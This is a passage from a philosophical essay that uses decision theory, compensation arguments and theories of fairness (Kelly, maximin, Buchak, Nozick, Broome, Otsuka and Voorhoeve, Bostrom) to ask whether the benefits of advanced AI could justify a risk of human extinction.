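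Kelly's rule, applied to the utilities in the payoff table, gives building AI a score of 0.9 × log 7 + 0.1 × log 0. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the status quo wins however large the dividend is. The strong conclusion then holds, but it would also hold for a one-in-a-trillion risk. Ziemba (2016) notes in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* that a Kelly bettor never stakes everything unless there is no chance of losing. Alexander, however, doesn't think people should always refuse tiny risks of extinction. He supposes, for example, that the first vaccination had a one-in-100-billion chance of producing a germ that killed everyone.

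Kelly's own limits on his rule matter here. He used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, and he said this had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. He conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune. The rule also requires that the gambler can reinvest his winnings and vary his stake. A gambler who can bet only one dollar a week and can't reinvest should put the whole dollar on the best bet available.

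If success brings lasting safety, building AI may involve only a few gambles, and nobody can limit the stake to half of humanity. Developers could split their research into smaller projects and stop if one goes badly. That may lower the chance of a catastrophe, but it doesn't reduce the number of people a catastrophe would kill.

Someone could still apply the logarithm to a single choice by claiming that it measures how good outcomes are. The economist Paul Samuelson objected to this claim, arguing that Kelly's rule maximises expected utility only for people whose utility is logarithmic. Even with logarithmic utility, the ban on gambling depends on treating extinction as zero wealth. Jones's formula is logarithmic when γ = 1, yet it allows large risks because he gives death a utility of 0 instead of treating it as life with zero consumption.

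Kelly's rule also allows enormous losses as long as they are not total. Ziemba describes a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with a 14% advantage. In 166 of 1,000 runs, the Kelly bettor ended with more than 100 times her starting money, but in one run her $1,000 shrank to $18. If people judged civilisation by the logarithm of its wealth, they should accept a 10% chance of losing 98% of that wealth in return for a 55% increase otherwise. But they should reject any chance of losing all of it, however large the possible increase. Survivors of the 98% loss could rebuild, which is a good reason to treat total loss as worse, but not as infinitely worse.

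### Maximin

Under *maximin*, people pick the option whose worst outcome is best. In the payoff table, the worst outcome is 0 for building AI and 6 for the status quo, so they should keep the status quo. Neither the size of the dividend nor the probability of catastrophe affects this choice, so they should refuse even a one-in-a-trillion risk of catastrophe.

Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that this rule makes most sense for people who have no idea how likely the outcomes are. People disagree widely about the risk from AI, but few would say they cannot tell whether it is 10% or one in a trillion.

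Maximin also treats any two gambles with the same worst outcome as equally good. An AI project with a 1% risk of extinction ties with one that has a 99% risk, so the rule gives no reason to make AI safer. The status quo's 6 in the table is an average over dangers such as nuclear war. If the table listed those dangers separately, the worst outcome of the status quo would be 0 too, and maximin would give no reason to avoid building AI. Kelly's rule fails in the same way, because both choices would score minus infinity.

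Easwaran shows how to break such ties by giving the worst outcome infinite weight while still giving the others some weight. Under one of his weightings, a choice that leads to extinction (utility 0) with probability p and otherwise has utility u scores u × log(1/p). If the status quo is perfectly safe, people must still refuse every risk of extinction. But if it carries a 1% risk of extinction and otherwise has utility 6, people should accept a total risk of up to 1.9% for a life worth 7, and up to 67% for a life worth 70. So when no choice is perfectly safe, larger benefits can outweigh extra risk even if the worst outcome has infinite weight.

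### Survival before every other good

A *lexical* rule ranks choices as a dictionary orders words, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same. Under a lexical rule that puts survival first, people choose whatever has the lowest probability of extinction, and consider wealth or health only to break ties. They should therefore prefer the status quo over building AI in the payoff table, and an AI project with a 1% risk of extinction over one with a 10% risk. Unlike maximin, this rule can still rank the choices when all of them carry some risk.

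The forum post *On extinction risk over time and AI* comes close to this rule. Its exception for AI that lowers the total risk of extinction fits the rule, but its exception for fates worse than extinction puts avoiding those fates ahead of survival.

If building AI raises the total risk at all, the lexical rule makes the strong conclusion true. But it also requires people to give up any other good for the smallest gain in safety. If closing every school lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, the rule would require governments to close them.

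The lexical rule does not always favour caution about AI either. Suppose humanity faces a 2% risk of extinction without AI and a 1.9% risk with it, but AI would leave the survivors with lives barely worth living. Under the rule, people should still build it because it lowers the risk of extinction.

### Extra weight without a ban

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a milder theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, in which people may give a benefit less weight than its probability if they would receive it in only some states. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) illustrates this with a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the job's.

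Buchak calculates the same total in steps. The start-up guarantees a utility of 1. It also offers an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least 2 more on top of that, and a 1% chance of a final 1. A person's attitude to risk is a function r, which turns the probability of each extra benefit into a weight. For a cautious person with r(p) = p², the start-up is worth only

1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10,

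so she should take the job.

For a choice with two possible outcomes, the formula is

u(worse) + r(probability of the better outcome) × (u(better) − u(worse)).

With r(p) = p², building AI in the payoff table scores 0 + 0.9² × 7 = 0.81 × 7 = 5.67. The status quo scores 6, so under this rule people should keep it, although expected utility theory favours building AI. The risk threshold falls from 14.3% to 1 − √(6/7), or about 7.4%.

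Buchak's theory captures part of the appeal of premise 3, since a cautious person gives less weight to a dividend that arrives only if people survive. But a larger dividend can make up for the lower weight. If it raised the value of survival to 70, building AI would score 56.7. A trivial risk barely lowers the score. With the original dividend, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction leaves it almost exactly at 7. Higher powers of p represent more cautious people.

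| Weighting r(p) | Threshold if survival is worth 7 | Threshold if survival is worth 70 |
|---|---|---|
| p (expected utility) | 14.3% | 91.4% |
| p² | 7.4% | 70.7% |
| p¹⁰ | 1.5% | 21.8% |
| p¹⁰⁰ | 0.15% | 2.4% |

No power of p lowers the threshold to zero. Easwaran explains that a rule cannot give the worst outcome absolute priority, as maximin does, if r runs from 0 to 1 and always rises with p. He traces the requirement that r always rise with p to Buchak's view of means-end reasoning, in which an improvement to any possible outcome must count for something. A larger dividend is such an improvement, but if utility has a ceiling, some risks stay too high however large the dividend is.

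The drop from 14.3% to 7.4% also assumes that the utilities of 6 and 7 stay the same. Jones got the 6 from what people pay to remove small risks of death, assuming that they weigh those risks by their probability. If people instead use r(p) = p², a small risk counts about double for them, and the same payments imply that a year of life is worth three years' consumption instead of six. With γ = 2, the 6 and 7 become 3 and 4, and the threshold rises back to 13.4%. Anyone defending the 7.4% figure has to explain why society should be more cautious about extinction than people are about their own deaths.

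### Changing plans, and outcomes worse than extinction

Buchak's theory gives up the independence axiom, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the most widely discussed worry about such theories is inconsistency over time. Suppose researchers have an even chance of finding a risk-free way to build AI worth 7. If they fail, people must choose between the gamble in the payoff table and the status quo. Planning today to gamble if the researchers fail gives a 95% chance of a utility of 7, which scores 0.95² × 7 = 6.32 with r(p) = p². Planning to keep the status quo scores 6 + 0.5² × 1 = 6.25, so people should plan to gamble. But if the researchers fail, the gamble scores only 5.67 and the status quo scores 6, so people should abandon their plan.

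Buchak argues that all the arguments that expected utility is the only rational rule fail. Her theory can therefore support more caution about AI, but a government that uses it may struggle to keep to its own plans.

Giving extra weight to the worst outcome protects humanity only if extinction is the worst outcome. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers a billion years in which most people live in constant pain, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. He gives this future a utility of −10¹⁹ and a probability of one in 10 million. He gives an equally long but very happy future a utility of 10¹⁹ and a probability of one in 100,000. Expected utility theory favours survival because the happy future is 100 times as likely.

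With r(p) = p², the weight of the happy future falls to one in 10 billion, while that of the miserable one roughly doubles, to two in 10 million. Under this rule, people should prefer a painless extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to reject his assumption that a future is as good as its total pleasure minus its total pain, and he leaves the question open. But anyone who uses a cautious rule to argue against AI should check whether that rule also favours extinction over the risk of a lasting tyranny.

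### A risk of 10⁻³⁰

A rule that lets no benefit offset a risk of ruin must forbid some ordinary acts, such as crossing a street. Häggström would refuse the taxi driver's offer to jump the bridge, but he would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ risk of death, because he takes a far greater risk whenever he crosses a street. He thinks the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing a street is also greater than 10⁻³⁰, since a wrong turn and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He would hardly be concerned if releasing an AI model carried a risk of 10⁻³⁰.

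Supporters of the lexical rule could answer that crossing a street might be as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one. This answer works only if the two chances are exactly equal. If they differed at all, that difference alone would determine whether to cross, whatever the reason for going out. People would have to make every daily choice by comparing probabilities of extinction that nobody can estimate.

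Expected utility theory can have a similar problem if people count every possible future life. Häggström notes that a 10⁻³⁰ risk of extinction amounts to trillions of expected deaths on some of Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future. He calls it completely impractical to take such calculations literally when crossing the street. This problem comes from the enormous population estimates, whereas a ban on all offsetting forbids a 10⁻³⁰ risk even if only the eight billion people now alive count.

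Supporters of the strong conclusion, that no gain can offset any risk of extinction, must therefore condemn even trivial risks of extinction, and they may have to condemn the status quo as well. They can avoid this by using a rule like Buchak's, but then a large enough dividend can outweigh some risk.

### A limit that no dividend can raise

They could instead set a limit on tolerable risk. Suppose people may add up to a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, but no more, however large the benefit. This rule allows them to cross the street but forbids the gamble in the payoff table.

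It is hard to explain why the limit isn't zero without appealing to benefits. The obvious explanation is that a limit of zero would make ordinary life impossible, but this appeals to the benefits of ordinary life. Benefits therefore help determine the limit, even if they can't justify exceeding it. Similarly, legislators weigh travel time against deaths when they set a speed limit, but a driver can't justify exceeding it by showing that his journey is unusually profitable. With such a limit, the strong conclusion could be true of every AI project that exceeds it, but not of the choice of limit.

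The limit must not depend on what a particular developer promises, or a bigger promise would raise it. One possible basis for the limit is the natural risk humanity already faces. If humanity could expect to last 300,000 years against natural dangers alone, a 10% risk from AI would equal about 30,000 years of natural risk. That comparison shows how large the AI risk is, but nobody is entitled to add a danger just because people already face one they can't avoid.

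A stronger ground would be a right not to be put in serious danger by others without consent. Such a right could explain why a larger dividend doesn't help, as in the case of the surgeon and the unwilling patient. Anyone who appeals to this right would also need to explain why very small risks don't violate it.

Like a Faust parameter, the limit would have to cover all projects together, and it should apply to the net risk from AI. If AI carried a 1% risk of extinction but removed a 3% risk from other causes, a limit applied only to the 1% would forbid the safer choice.

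Finally, people need to decide how much evidence to require that a risk is below the limit. Häggström recalls that three physicists on the Manhattan Project studied whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They judged it very unlikely, but their report called further work "highly desirable". The first nuclear test went ahead in July 1945 anyway. The people in charge of it did not know, as physicists do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

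## Outweighing a loss and compensating the person who bears it

People might object less to others endangering them if whoever caused the harm could always compensate them afterwards. Nobody could do that after extinction, so premise 3 is true if it is about compensation. How much this matters is less clear, because people also run many risks for which no one could ever compensate them.

### Paying for a harm afterwards

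In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) pictures a person's rights as a boundary around her. He asks whether others may cross it without her consent, for instance by breaking her arm, if they fully compensate her.

Nozick doubts that compensation is always enough to make harming someone permissible. If someone breaks a woman's arm and compensates her fully, she is only as well off as before, while he keeps the whole benefit of a deal she never agreed to. If anyone could break arms as long as they paid, people would also live in fear, and those who were afraid but never injured would get no compensation. Some injuries also can't be compensated, so a rule that allows them only with full compensation forbids them in practice.

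The dead can't be compensated, so a rule that let AI developers kill people only if they compensated the dead would forbid them to kill anyone. But it wouldn't settle whether they may run a risk of killing people, because if all goes well there are no dead to compensate. The dividend could, however, make up for the dread of an AI catastrophe, because people suffer that dread even if humanity survives and the dividend is paid.

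Nozick admits that risk is a hard subject for anyone who starts from rights. Nearly every act has some chance of injuring somebody, and he sees no principled way to decide which probabilities are too high. He considers forbidding risky acts only when the person has too little money or insurance to pay any victims. This rule would forbid an AI company from risking extinction, since neither the company nor its insurer would be there to pay. But Nozick worries that it would also forbid many ordinary acts.

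He adds that people who ban a dangerous activity may owe something to those they stop. If others forbid an epileptic to drive, for example, they should compensate him for the disadvantage this causes. Nozick uses the same principle to defend a minimal state. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he thinks that people who enforce their own rights privately put everyone around them at great risk, so a state may stop them but must compensate them. Warren's *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that this defence of the state fails at every step, though someone could reject the defence and keep the principle.

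If governments banned advanced AI, its developers would be alive to receive any compensation they were due, whereas nobody can compensate the victims of extinction. But a ban might also deprive a dying patient of a drug that would have saved her, and nobody could compensate her either. An objection to AI based only on uncompensated deaths therefore also counts against a ban. Opponents of AI can answer that the illness kills the patient, not the ban, but that answer relies on the difference between killing people and failing to save them.

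### Losses that money cannot replace

Many losses short of death are also hard to make good. The economists Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, studied what they called irreplaceable commodities, which range from family snapshots and pets to the life of a spouse or child. They measured the value of such a thing in two ways. The *compensation* C is the payment that would leave someone with wealth W as well off without it as she was with it:

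u(W + C, without it) = u(W, with it).

The *ransom* R is the most she would pay to keep it:

u(W, without it) = u(W − R, with it).

The ransom a person would pay to save her life can never exceed her wealth, but the compensation she would require to give it up may be infinite. Someone with $50,000 might therefore pay at most $50,000 to save her life, yet refuse to give it up for any sum.

Cook and Graham found that people often have good reason not to insure such things fully, even at a fair price. Suppose someone with $100,000 would pay up to $50,000 to save her dog. Under one of their formulas, which uses logarithmic utility, she would need $100,000 to make up for losing the dog, yet she should buy no insurance on it. Insurance moves money from the state where she has the dog to the one where she has lost it. That helps only if an extra dollar would do more for her after the loss, and under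 this formula it would help her equally whether or not she lost the dog.

For the same reason, parents do not usually insure a small child's life for what the child is worth to them. Cook and Graham expect a household to insure each member for the income the household would lose plus the cost of a funeral. They expect it to want a negative amount of insurance on a dependent child, because the child costs the household money.

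This weakens premise 3 as a rule for people's own choices. Parents who drive their child to the seaside accept a small risk of a loss that no insurer could fully compensate, and they may rationally decline even the partial compensation available. As with surgery, the lack of compensation doesn't make the gamble unreasonable. Compensation may matter more when someone else imposes the risk, since the parents chose to make the trip.

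Extinction is a more complete loss than any in Cook and Graham's theory. They point out that fair insurance requires a large group of insurers whose total wealth is the same in every state of the world. That is roughly true of house fires, since most houses don't burn in any given year, but extinction would leave no insurers or policyholders. They also repeat the economist E. J. Mishan's observation that a destitute man might accept a finite payment for his own life if the money would save his family, but in extinction his family would die too.

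### Could the winners pay the losers?

Governments rarely ask everyone who would lose from a project how much compensation they would accept. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a more lenient test, now known as the Kaldor–Hicks test. A project passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Suppose a new railway is worth $10 million to travellers and its noise costs villagers $6 million. The railway passes because the travellers could pay the villagers $6 million and keep $4 million.

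The travellers don't actually have to pay, so the railway can pass the test while the villagers get nothing. The test measures whether gains outweigh losses, although it uses the language of compensation. The philosopher Broome (1978) wrote in *Trying to Value a Life* that most people by then recognised such a test as invalid unless the winners really do pay.

| Harm | Who could pay | Who could receive the payment |
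|---|---|---|
| A railway's noise disturbs a village | Travellers | The villagers |
| An accident kills a railway worker | The railway and its customers | The worker's family, but not the worker |
| AI kills a third of humanity | Survivors | Surviving relatives, but not the dead |
| AI kills everyone | Nobody | Nobody |

In the last row even the hypothetical payment is impossible, because everyone is a loser and there are no winners.

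A defender of the gamble can still apply the test before anyone knows whether humanity will survive. Each person would name the benefit she would want in return for running the risk, and the project would pass if the dividend could cover all of these benefits. Most people might name a finite figure, even though none would accept any sum in return for certain death.

### A price that depends on ignorance

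Broome's paper attacks Mishan's proposal to price the risk of death instead of the death itself. Mishan meant the proposal to solve a puzzle. If death is immediate and the victim cannot leave the money to anyone, no finite sum compensates her, so the cost of any project that kills someone is infinite. Yet one death would not automatically make a project wrong if it spared millions of people great suffering.

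Suppose a project will kill one person in a town of 10,000, and nobody knows whom. At the value of life behind Jones's figures, each resident might accept $1,000 to run a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so $10 million would satisfy them all. The project passes if it is worth more than that. If the victim had known beforehand that she would die, she would have refused any sum and the project would have failed.

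Broome asks why the list should make such a difference. In one of his cases, a computer has put the victims' names in a sealed box, and the project passes only because nobody has opened it. In another, the government wants to close the only treatment centre for a rare, fatal disease. It knows from laboratory tests who has the disease but hasn't told them, so they accept a small payment for what they think is a small risk. Mishan's method can also rank a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a single known person.

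Linnerooth, in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, observes that the public appears to prefer saving known people in present danger, such as a coal miner trapped underground, to preventing future dangers to people who can't yet be identified. Broome thinks that whether the victims are known should not affect the value of their lives. A thousand particular people are going to die, and they accept the money only because they don't know they will be the ones. The government doesn't know who they are either, but it knows that someone will die whom no payment could satisfy.

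In a later lecture, *How to value a person's life*, Broome adds that such payments are a poor measure even of a risk. The higher a person's risk of death, the less use money is to her, so the payment she needs grows faster than the risk. The table uses Jones's formula to show how much faster, with γ = 2 and a status quo that never improves. It gives the consumption that would make up for a given risk of death if she receives it only when she survives.

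| Risk of death | Consumption needed, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 |
| 5% | 1.46 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 14% | 43 |
| 15% | No amount is enough |

A 10% risk is ten times as bad as a 1% risk, but the extra consumption needed to offset it is about 31 times as large, partly because extra wealth is worth less to people as they get richer.

Broome does not support the strong conclusion. He says he is not claiming that life has infinite value, and he sees no reason to think that every project that kills someone is wrong. A compensation test can show that a project is good, provided the winners pay the compensation, but it can't show that a project is bad. He compares it to a test that uses roses instead of money. If no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, nobody would conclude that fine weather is infinitely valuable. He thinks money is similarly inadequate for measuring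 life and death, where "even the measuring rod of money is not long enough".

### When either everyone dies or no one does

In Broome's examples, the government knows that someone will die but not who. With extinction, we already know who would die, but not whether it will happen.

This removes an important step from his argument. In the town's case, he can say before the project begins that $10 million is too little, because one resident is certain to die. In the payoff table, there is a 90% chance that AI kills nobody, and in that case people who share in the dividend have no reason to regret accepting it. If Broome's sealed box held the answer about AI, the paper inside would read either "everyone" or "nobody". Opening it might lead people to reject a gamble they would have accepted, or to accept one they would have refused.

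Two of Broome's complaints still apply. If a developer could easily find out whether its AI was dangerous and chose not to, it would be leaving the box shut because that suited it. A developer that kept evidence of danger secret would be acting like the government that hid the test results. By the figures in the table, someone who believed the risk was 1% would accept 6% more consumption as compensation, when the true risk might be 10% and require three times as much. People's willingness to accept little compensation is evidence that they find the gamble worthwhile only if they know as much about the risk as the developer does.

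### Whether the person who might lose is the person who might gain

Someone who gambles on another person's behalf can sometimes justify the gamble to her when she loses, even without compensating her. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, imagine a person who will soon develop either a slight impairment or a very severe one, with equal probability. She can take only one of two treatments, and must do so before she knows which impairment she will have. The first would help only if the impairment is severe, and the second only if it is slight. She considers the treatments equally good for her, and a stranger choosing for her sake alone could reasonably agree.

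Now suppose that half of a group of people will develop the severe impairment and half the slight one. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger should no longer be indifferent but should help those who will be worse off. The slight improvement would go to different people, so it would not help those with the severe impairment.

They make the point more generally with a chance of a gain and an equal chance of a smaller loss. The possible gain can justify the risk when one person faces both, but it may not when one person has only the chance of the gain and another has only the risk of the loss, because the second person never stood to benefit. In a later chapter, *Equality versus Priority*, they say that however the gamble turned out, a decision-maker could tell the single person that he had weighed her own possible gains and losses and done the best he could for her with the information he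 had.

This is a justification, but it does not reduce her loss. The surgeon in the earlier example could give it to the family of the patient who died on the operating table. After an AI catastrophe, it would be equally true of anyone whose prospects AI had improved.

*In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) disputes the contrast between one person and two. Porter defends the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whether or not anyone else is better off. On that view, sparing someone the severe impairment is more important than sparing her the slight one, even when she is the only person involved. He finds this quite natural and thinks the opposite intuition is too weak to settle the question. If Porter is right, the gamble on AI becomes harder to defend, because even a person's own chance of a long and wealthy life would count for less against her risk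 of losing everything.

Porter also reports the philosopher David Brink's warning that if only a gain to the same person could make up for a loss, the only permissible changes would be those that left nobody worse off. That would rule out most taxes and planning decisions. Otsuka and Voorhoeve need only the milder claim that gains to other people do less to justify a loss than gains to the person who bears it.

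### The old, the young, the excluded and the unborn

Whether someone's own prospects justify the risk to her depends on what she could lose and gain. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone at once, and otherwise gives everyone with access to its medicine five more years of life. By the same calculation as in Bostrom's simplest model, if someone has L years left and would gain g more, the gamble raises her life expectancy as long as the risk is below g/(L + g).

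| Person | Years left without AI | Years left if AI succeeds | Expected years with a 10% risk | Highest risk that is in her interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and sick | 2 | 7 | 6.3 | 71% |
| Young and healthy | 60 | 65 | 58.5 | 7.7% |
| Excluded from the dividend | 40 | 40 | 36 | 0% |

As Bostrom argues, the sick old person has a strong reason of her own to want the gamble, and she loses only two years if it goes wrong. The young person loses by it on average, but if AI gave her seven more years instead of five, she would expect 60.3 years and the gamble would just be worth it. With anything like Bostrom's 1,400 years, she would gain enormously.

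The size of the dividend makes no difference to the excluded person. She might live in a country that cannot buy the medicine, or have a condition it doesn't treat. She runs the same risk of death as everyone else and gains nothing if AI succeeds, so nobody can tell her that the gamble was for her own good. If AI also took her job, she would be worse off even if humanity survived. The strong conclusion comes closest to being true in her case, since benefits to other people give her no self-interested reason to accept any risk.

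An expected-value sum can hide an uncompensated loss. The old person and the excluded person have 42 years left between them without AI and an expected 42.3 with it. The gamble raises the total because the old person's expected gain of 4.3 years outweighs the excluded person's expected loss of four, but nothing compensates the excluded person for that loss.

*Equality versus Priority* includes a similar case from *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey 2012). A parent is considering moving two children, Denise and Edmund, to a suburb whose school may turn out well or badly. If only Denise would be affected either way, a large enough chance of benefit to her can justify the move, but it is much harder to justify if Denise would get the benefit and Edmund would bear the burden. The excluded person is in Edmund's position, except that the people who stand to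 gain run the same risk as she does.

She may have a further complaint if AI succeeds. *Risk and Unfairness*, an article in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, argues that it can be unfair for some people to be better off at the expense of others. If humanity survives, she would be alive and no poorer than before, but other people would enjoy gains they got partly by risking her life.

The idea of compensation is harder to apply to people who are not yet born. If AI kills everyone, they will never exist, so none of them will have lost a life without compensation. If AI succeeds, it will probably change who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born later would not have existed without it. That makes it hard to say that AI made them better off than they would otherwise have been.

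Some theories of fairness also work badly when applied to people who might never exist. *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed* (O'Brien 2026) discusses a case of Otsuka's in which one outcome seems fairly clearly better than another. A theory that gives priority to the badly off can explain why, but one that treats inequality as bad seems unable to.

Premise 3 therefore barely applies to the loss of future generations, which many people think is the worst thing about extinction, because a rule about compensation covers only victims who exist. Someone who wants to count the billions of people who would never live has to argue instead about whether AI's benefits outweigh that loss. Children born after the decision to build AI and before a catastrophe are different, because they would exist and would lose their lives, and they could have had no say in the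 decision.

### What correlated risk does to fairness

If 10% of people died so that the rest could have better lives, the dead would have an obvious complaint against the survivors. Nobody would have that complaint if humanity went extinct, because nobody would prosper while others died.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, describe two boys, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with moderately poor sight (a utility of 0.8). The second gives one boy perfect sight (1) and leaves the other with very poor sight (0.65), and each boy is equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine gives each boy an expected utility of 0.825, so it seems better for both.

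Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the stranger should still choose the first medicine, if what matters is how well off the boys end up. If she knew which boy would be the unlucky one, she would choose it for his sake, whether he was Bill or Adam. Since she would make the same choice either way, she should make it now.

They point out that this reasoning does not apply when outcomes are perfectly correlated. If the second medicine gave both boys perfect sight or left both with very poor sight, the stranger would want it in the first case but not in the second, so she could not infer what she would choose if she knew more. The gamble on AI is correlated in this way for people who share in the dividend. If the risk instead fell on each person separately, as with the eight billion operations, many people would be sure to die, and anyone who would refuse to sacrifice them knowing who they were should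 also refuse before knowing.

The complaint about inequality disappears only if AI kills everyone or no one. If a takeover killed only some people and a few of the survivors benefited, the dead and their families could still have that complaint.

It would also be strange to count the missing complaint as a point in favour of extinction. Philosophers raise a similar worry, the *levelling-down objection*, against the view that inequality is bad in itself. Disabling a healthy child would make that child equal to a disabled one, and critics say this would not be better in any respect. Otsuka and Voorhoeve reply that it would be better in one respect, because it would remove an unfairness, though it could still be worse overall. Even someone who agrees with them about the children should take little comfort from the fairness of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

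Other complaints don't depend on survivors. The young person in the table can object that the gamble lowers her life expectancy for the sake of people who have less to lose. The excluded person can object that she has no chance of gaining from it. Even the sick old person, who has every reason to want the gamble, can object if the developers never asked her or misled her about the risk.

### Fair prospects instead of compensation

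In the catastrophe state, then, the dividend compensates no one, and neither does having had a chance of receiving it. As Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve put it, an unrealized chance does not make up for the well-being a person missed, though it may mean that others treated her more fairly.

Defenders of the gamble can accept all of this and reply that they never claimed to compensate anyone. In their view, a risk is justified if it gives each person better prospects than she would have without it, judged on the best evidence available at the time.

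Broome would answer that prospects are only expectations, and that a project should be judged by what it does to people. His answer is strong when someone is certain to die, as in the town of 10,000, but weaker when there may be no victims, because nobody then knows what the project will do to people. Otsuka and Voorhoeve give prospects some weight even when they think them insufficient. Their *Reply to Crisp* (2011) considers a treatment that improves everyone's prospects but leaves whoever turns out worst off in a very bad state. They think providing it is wrong, but less wrong than if everyone had known from the start who would do badly. That objection to relying on prospects does not apply when the risk is perfectly correlated.

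So the reply works only if it is true of each person separately, because a rise in the average doesn't help someone whose own prospects get worse. With a 10% risk and five extra years of life, defenders could offer this justification to the sick old person but not to the young one, unless they found a larger benefit for the young person or a way to lower the risk. They could not offer it to the excluded person at any level of risk unless they gave her a share of the gains.

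## Permission to impose risk on condition that the gains are shared

Giving the excluded person a share of the gains would answer one of her complaints, that she bears the risk only for other people's benefit. This suggests the *benefit-conditioned permission*, the view that developers may expose people to a risk provided those people share in the gains. The view starts from a sound idea about fairness, but whether it limits the risk at all depends on what "share" means.

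### Why those who share the risk should share the gains

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that everyone endangered by a project to build superintelligence should get a reasonable share of the benefits, which means at least every human alive at the time. They give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would run the same risk of extinction as the builders, so they argue that fairness entitles her to a commensurate part of the benefits "if things turn out well".

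Bostrom and colleagues also give people a selfish reason to want the gains shared. Nobody can be sure who will build superintelligence or where, and extra money is worth less to people the more they have. Most people should therefore prefer a modest but certain share of the gains to a small chance of owning nearly all of them. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to insurance. But the insurance only moves money between outcomes in which humanity survives, from those where a person would have been rich to those where she would have been poor, so it cannot compensate anyone for extinction.

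Sharing the gains could also be cheap. If AI made the world's output ten times as large, one per cent of the new total would equal a tenth of today's output, or roughly $1,400 a year for every person alive. That would double the income of someone who lives on about $4 a day.

Bostrom and colleagues turn the idea into a general Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself, especially where nobody could fully compensate them for the harm because they would be dead or the person responsible could not pay. They caution that charging people for the risks they impose on others, without crediting them for the benefits they bring, could discourage useful innovation and leave incentives worse than if policymakers had ignored both the risks and the benefits.

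Bostrom and colleagues treat sharing as one of several desirable features of AI policy, along with AI safety. None of this implies that sharing makes a risk permissible, since a project could share its gains perfectly and still be far too dangerous. The benefit-conditioned permission treats a requirement of fairness as sufficient grounds for going ahead with a project.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson comes closer to permitting such risks. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Taken strictly, that right would forbid driving, so he allows other considerations to override it. Drivers, for example, can be said to exchange risks, since each accepts some danger from the others' cars and all benefit from being able to drive. Hansson extends this idea to society as a whole. On his criterion, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable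 if and only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

This criterion is stricter than an expected-value sum because the system must benefit each person exposed, so a developer cannot meet it just by showing that total gains exceed total losses. But a person need not gain from every risk she bears. A villager who lives near a chemical works and never uses its products may still benefit from a system in which other people live near the factories that make her medicines.

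AI fits badly in the same bundle, because bundling makes sense for risks too small and too numerous to judge one by one, and a 10% chance that everyone dies is big enough to judge separately. A defender of the gamble might argue that the girl in Azerbaijan already gains so much from other people's risk-taking that one more risk is fair. But she would keep the benefits of cars, factories and vaccines if nobody built advanced AI, so they are already part of the status quo's 6 in the payoff table.

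### Three readings of the condition

"Provided they share in the gains" can mean that people actually receive the gains (*delivery*), that someone has made a binding promise to share them (*commitment*), or that each person's prospects improve (*prospects*). The table applies each reading to the gamble with a 10% risk, assuming that everyone would share the dividend equally.

| Reading | If AI would spare people | If AI would kill everyone | When people can tell |
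|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Met once people receive the dividend | Not met | Only afterwards |
| Commitment | Met | Met | Before anyone builds the AI |
| Prospects | Met, since 6.3 is more than 6 | Met, since 6.3 is more than 6 | Before anyone builds the AI, if they know the risk |

If people must actually receive the gains, the condition fails whenever a catastrophe occurs. A developer who builds AI then has a 10% chance of acting wrongly, and cannot find out whether it has done so until it is too late to choose differently.

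The philosopher Bernard Williams took seriously the idea that only success can justify some choices. In his essay *Moral Luck* (1976), he imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. Williams thinks only becoming a great painter could justify this, and the painter cannot know when he leaves whether he will become one. Williams distinguishes two kinds of failure. If an injury on the way stops the painter from working, he never learns whether he was right to go. If he reaches Tahiti and turns out to have no great gift, the project itself has failed and he was not justified.

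If an AI killed everyone because its builders got its goals wrong, the project itself would have failed, as the painter's does if he lacks talent. A war that destroyed the data centres before anyone finished the AI would be more like the painter's injury.

Williams was writing about how someone can look back on his own decision. He did not propose a rule about what people may do to others, and his essay offers little support for one. He thought that even a great painter might be unable to justify himself to the family he left. Similarly, people who objected to the gamble on AI could still object after the dividend arrived.

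The two cases also differ because the painter would live to see himself fail, whereas a developer whose AI killed everyone would not. Any developer who can look back on the gamble will find that it did not end in extinction, however reckless it was. Likewise, a government that enforced the delivery reading could punish a company that survived and kept the money, but not one that caused extinction.

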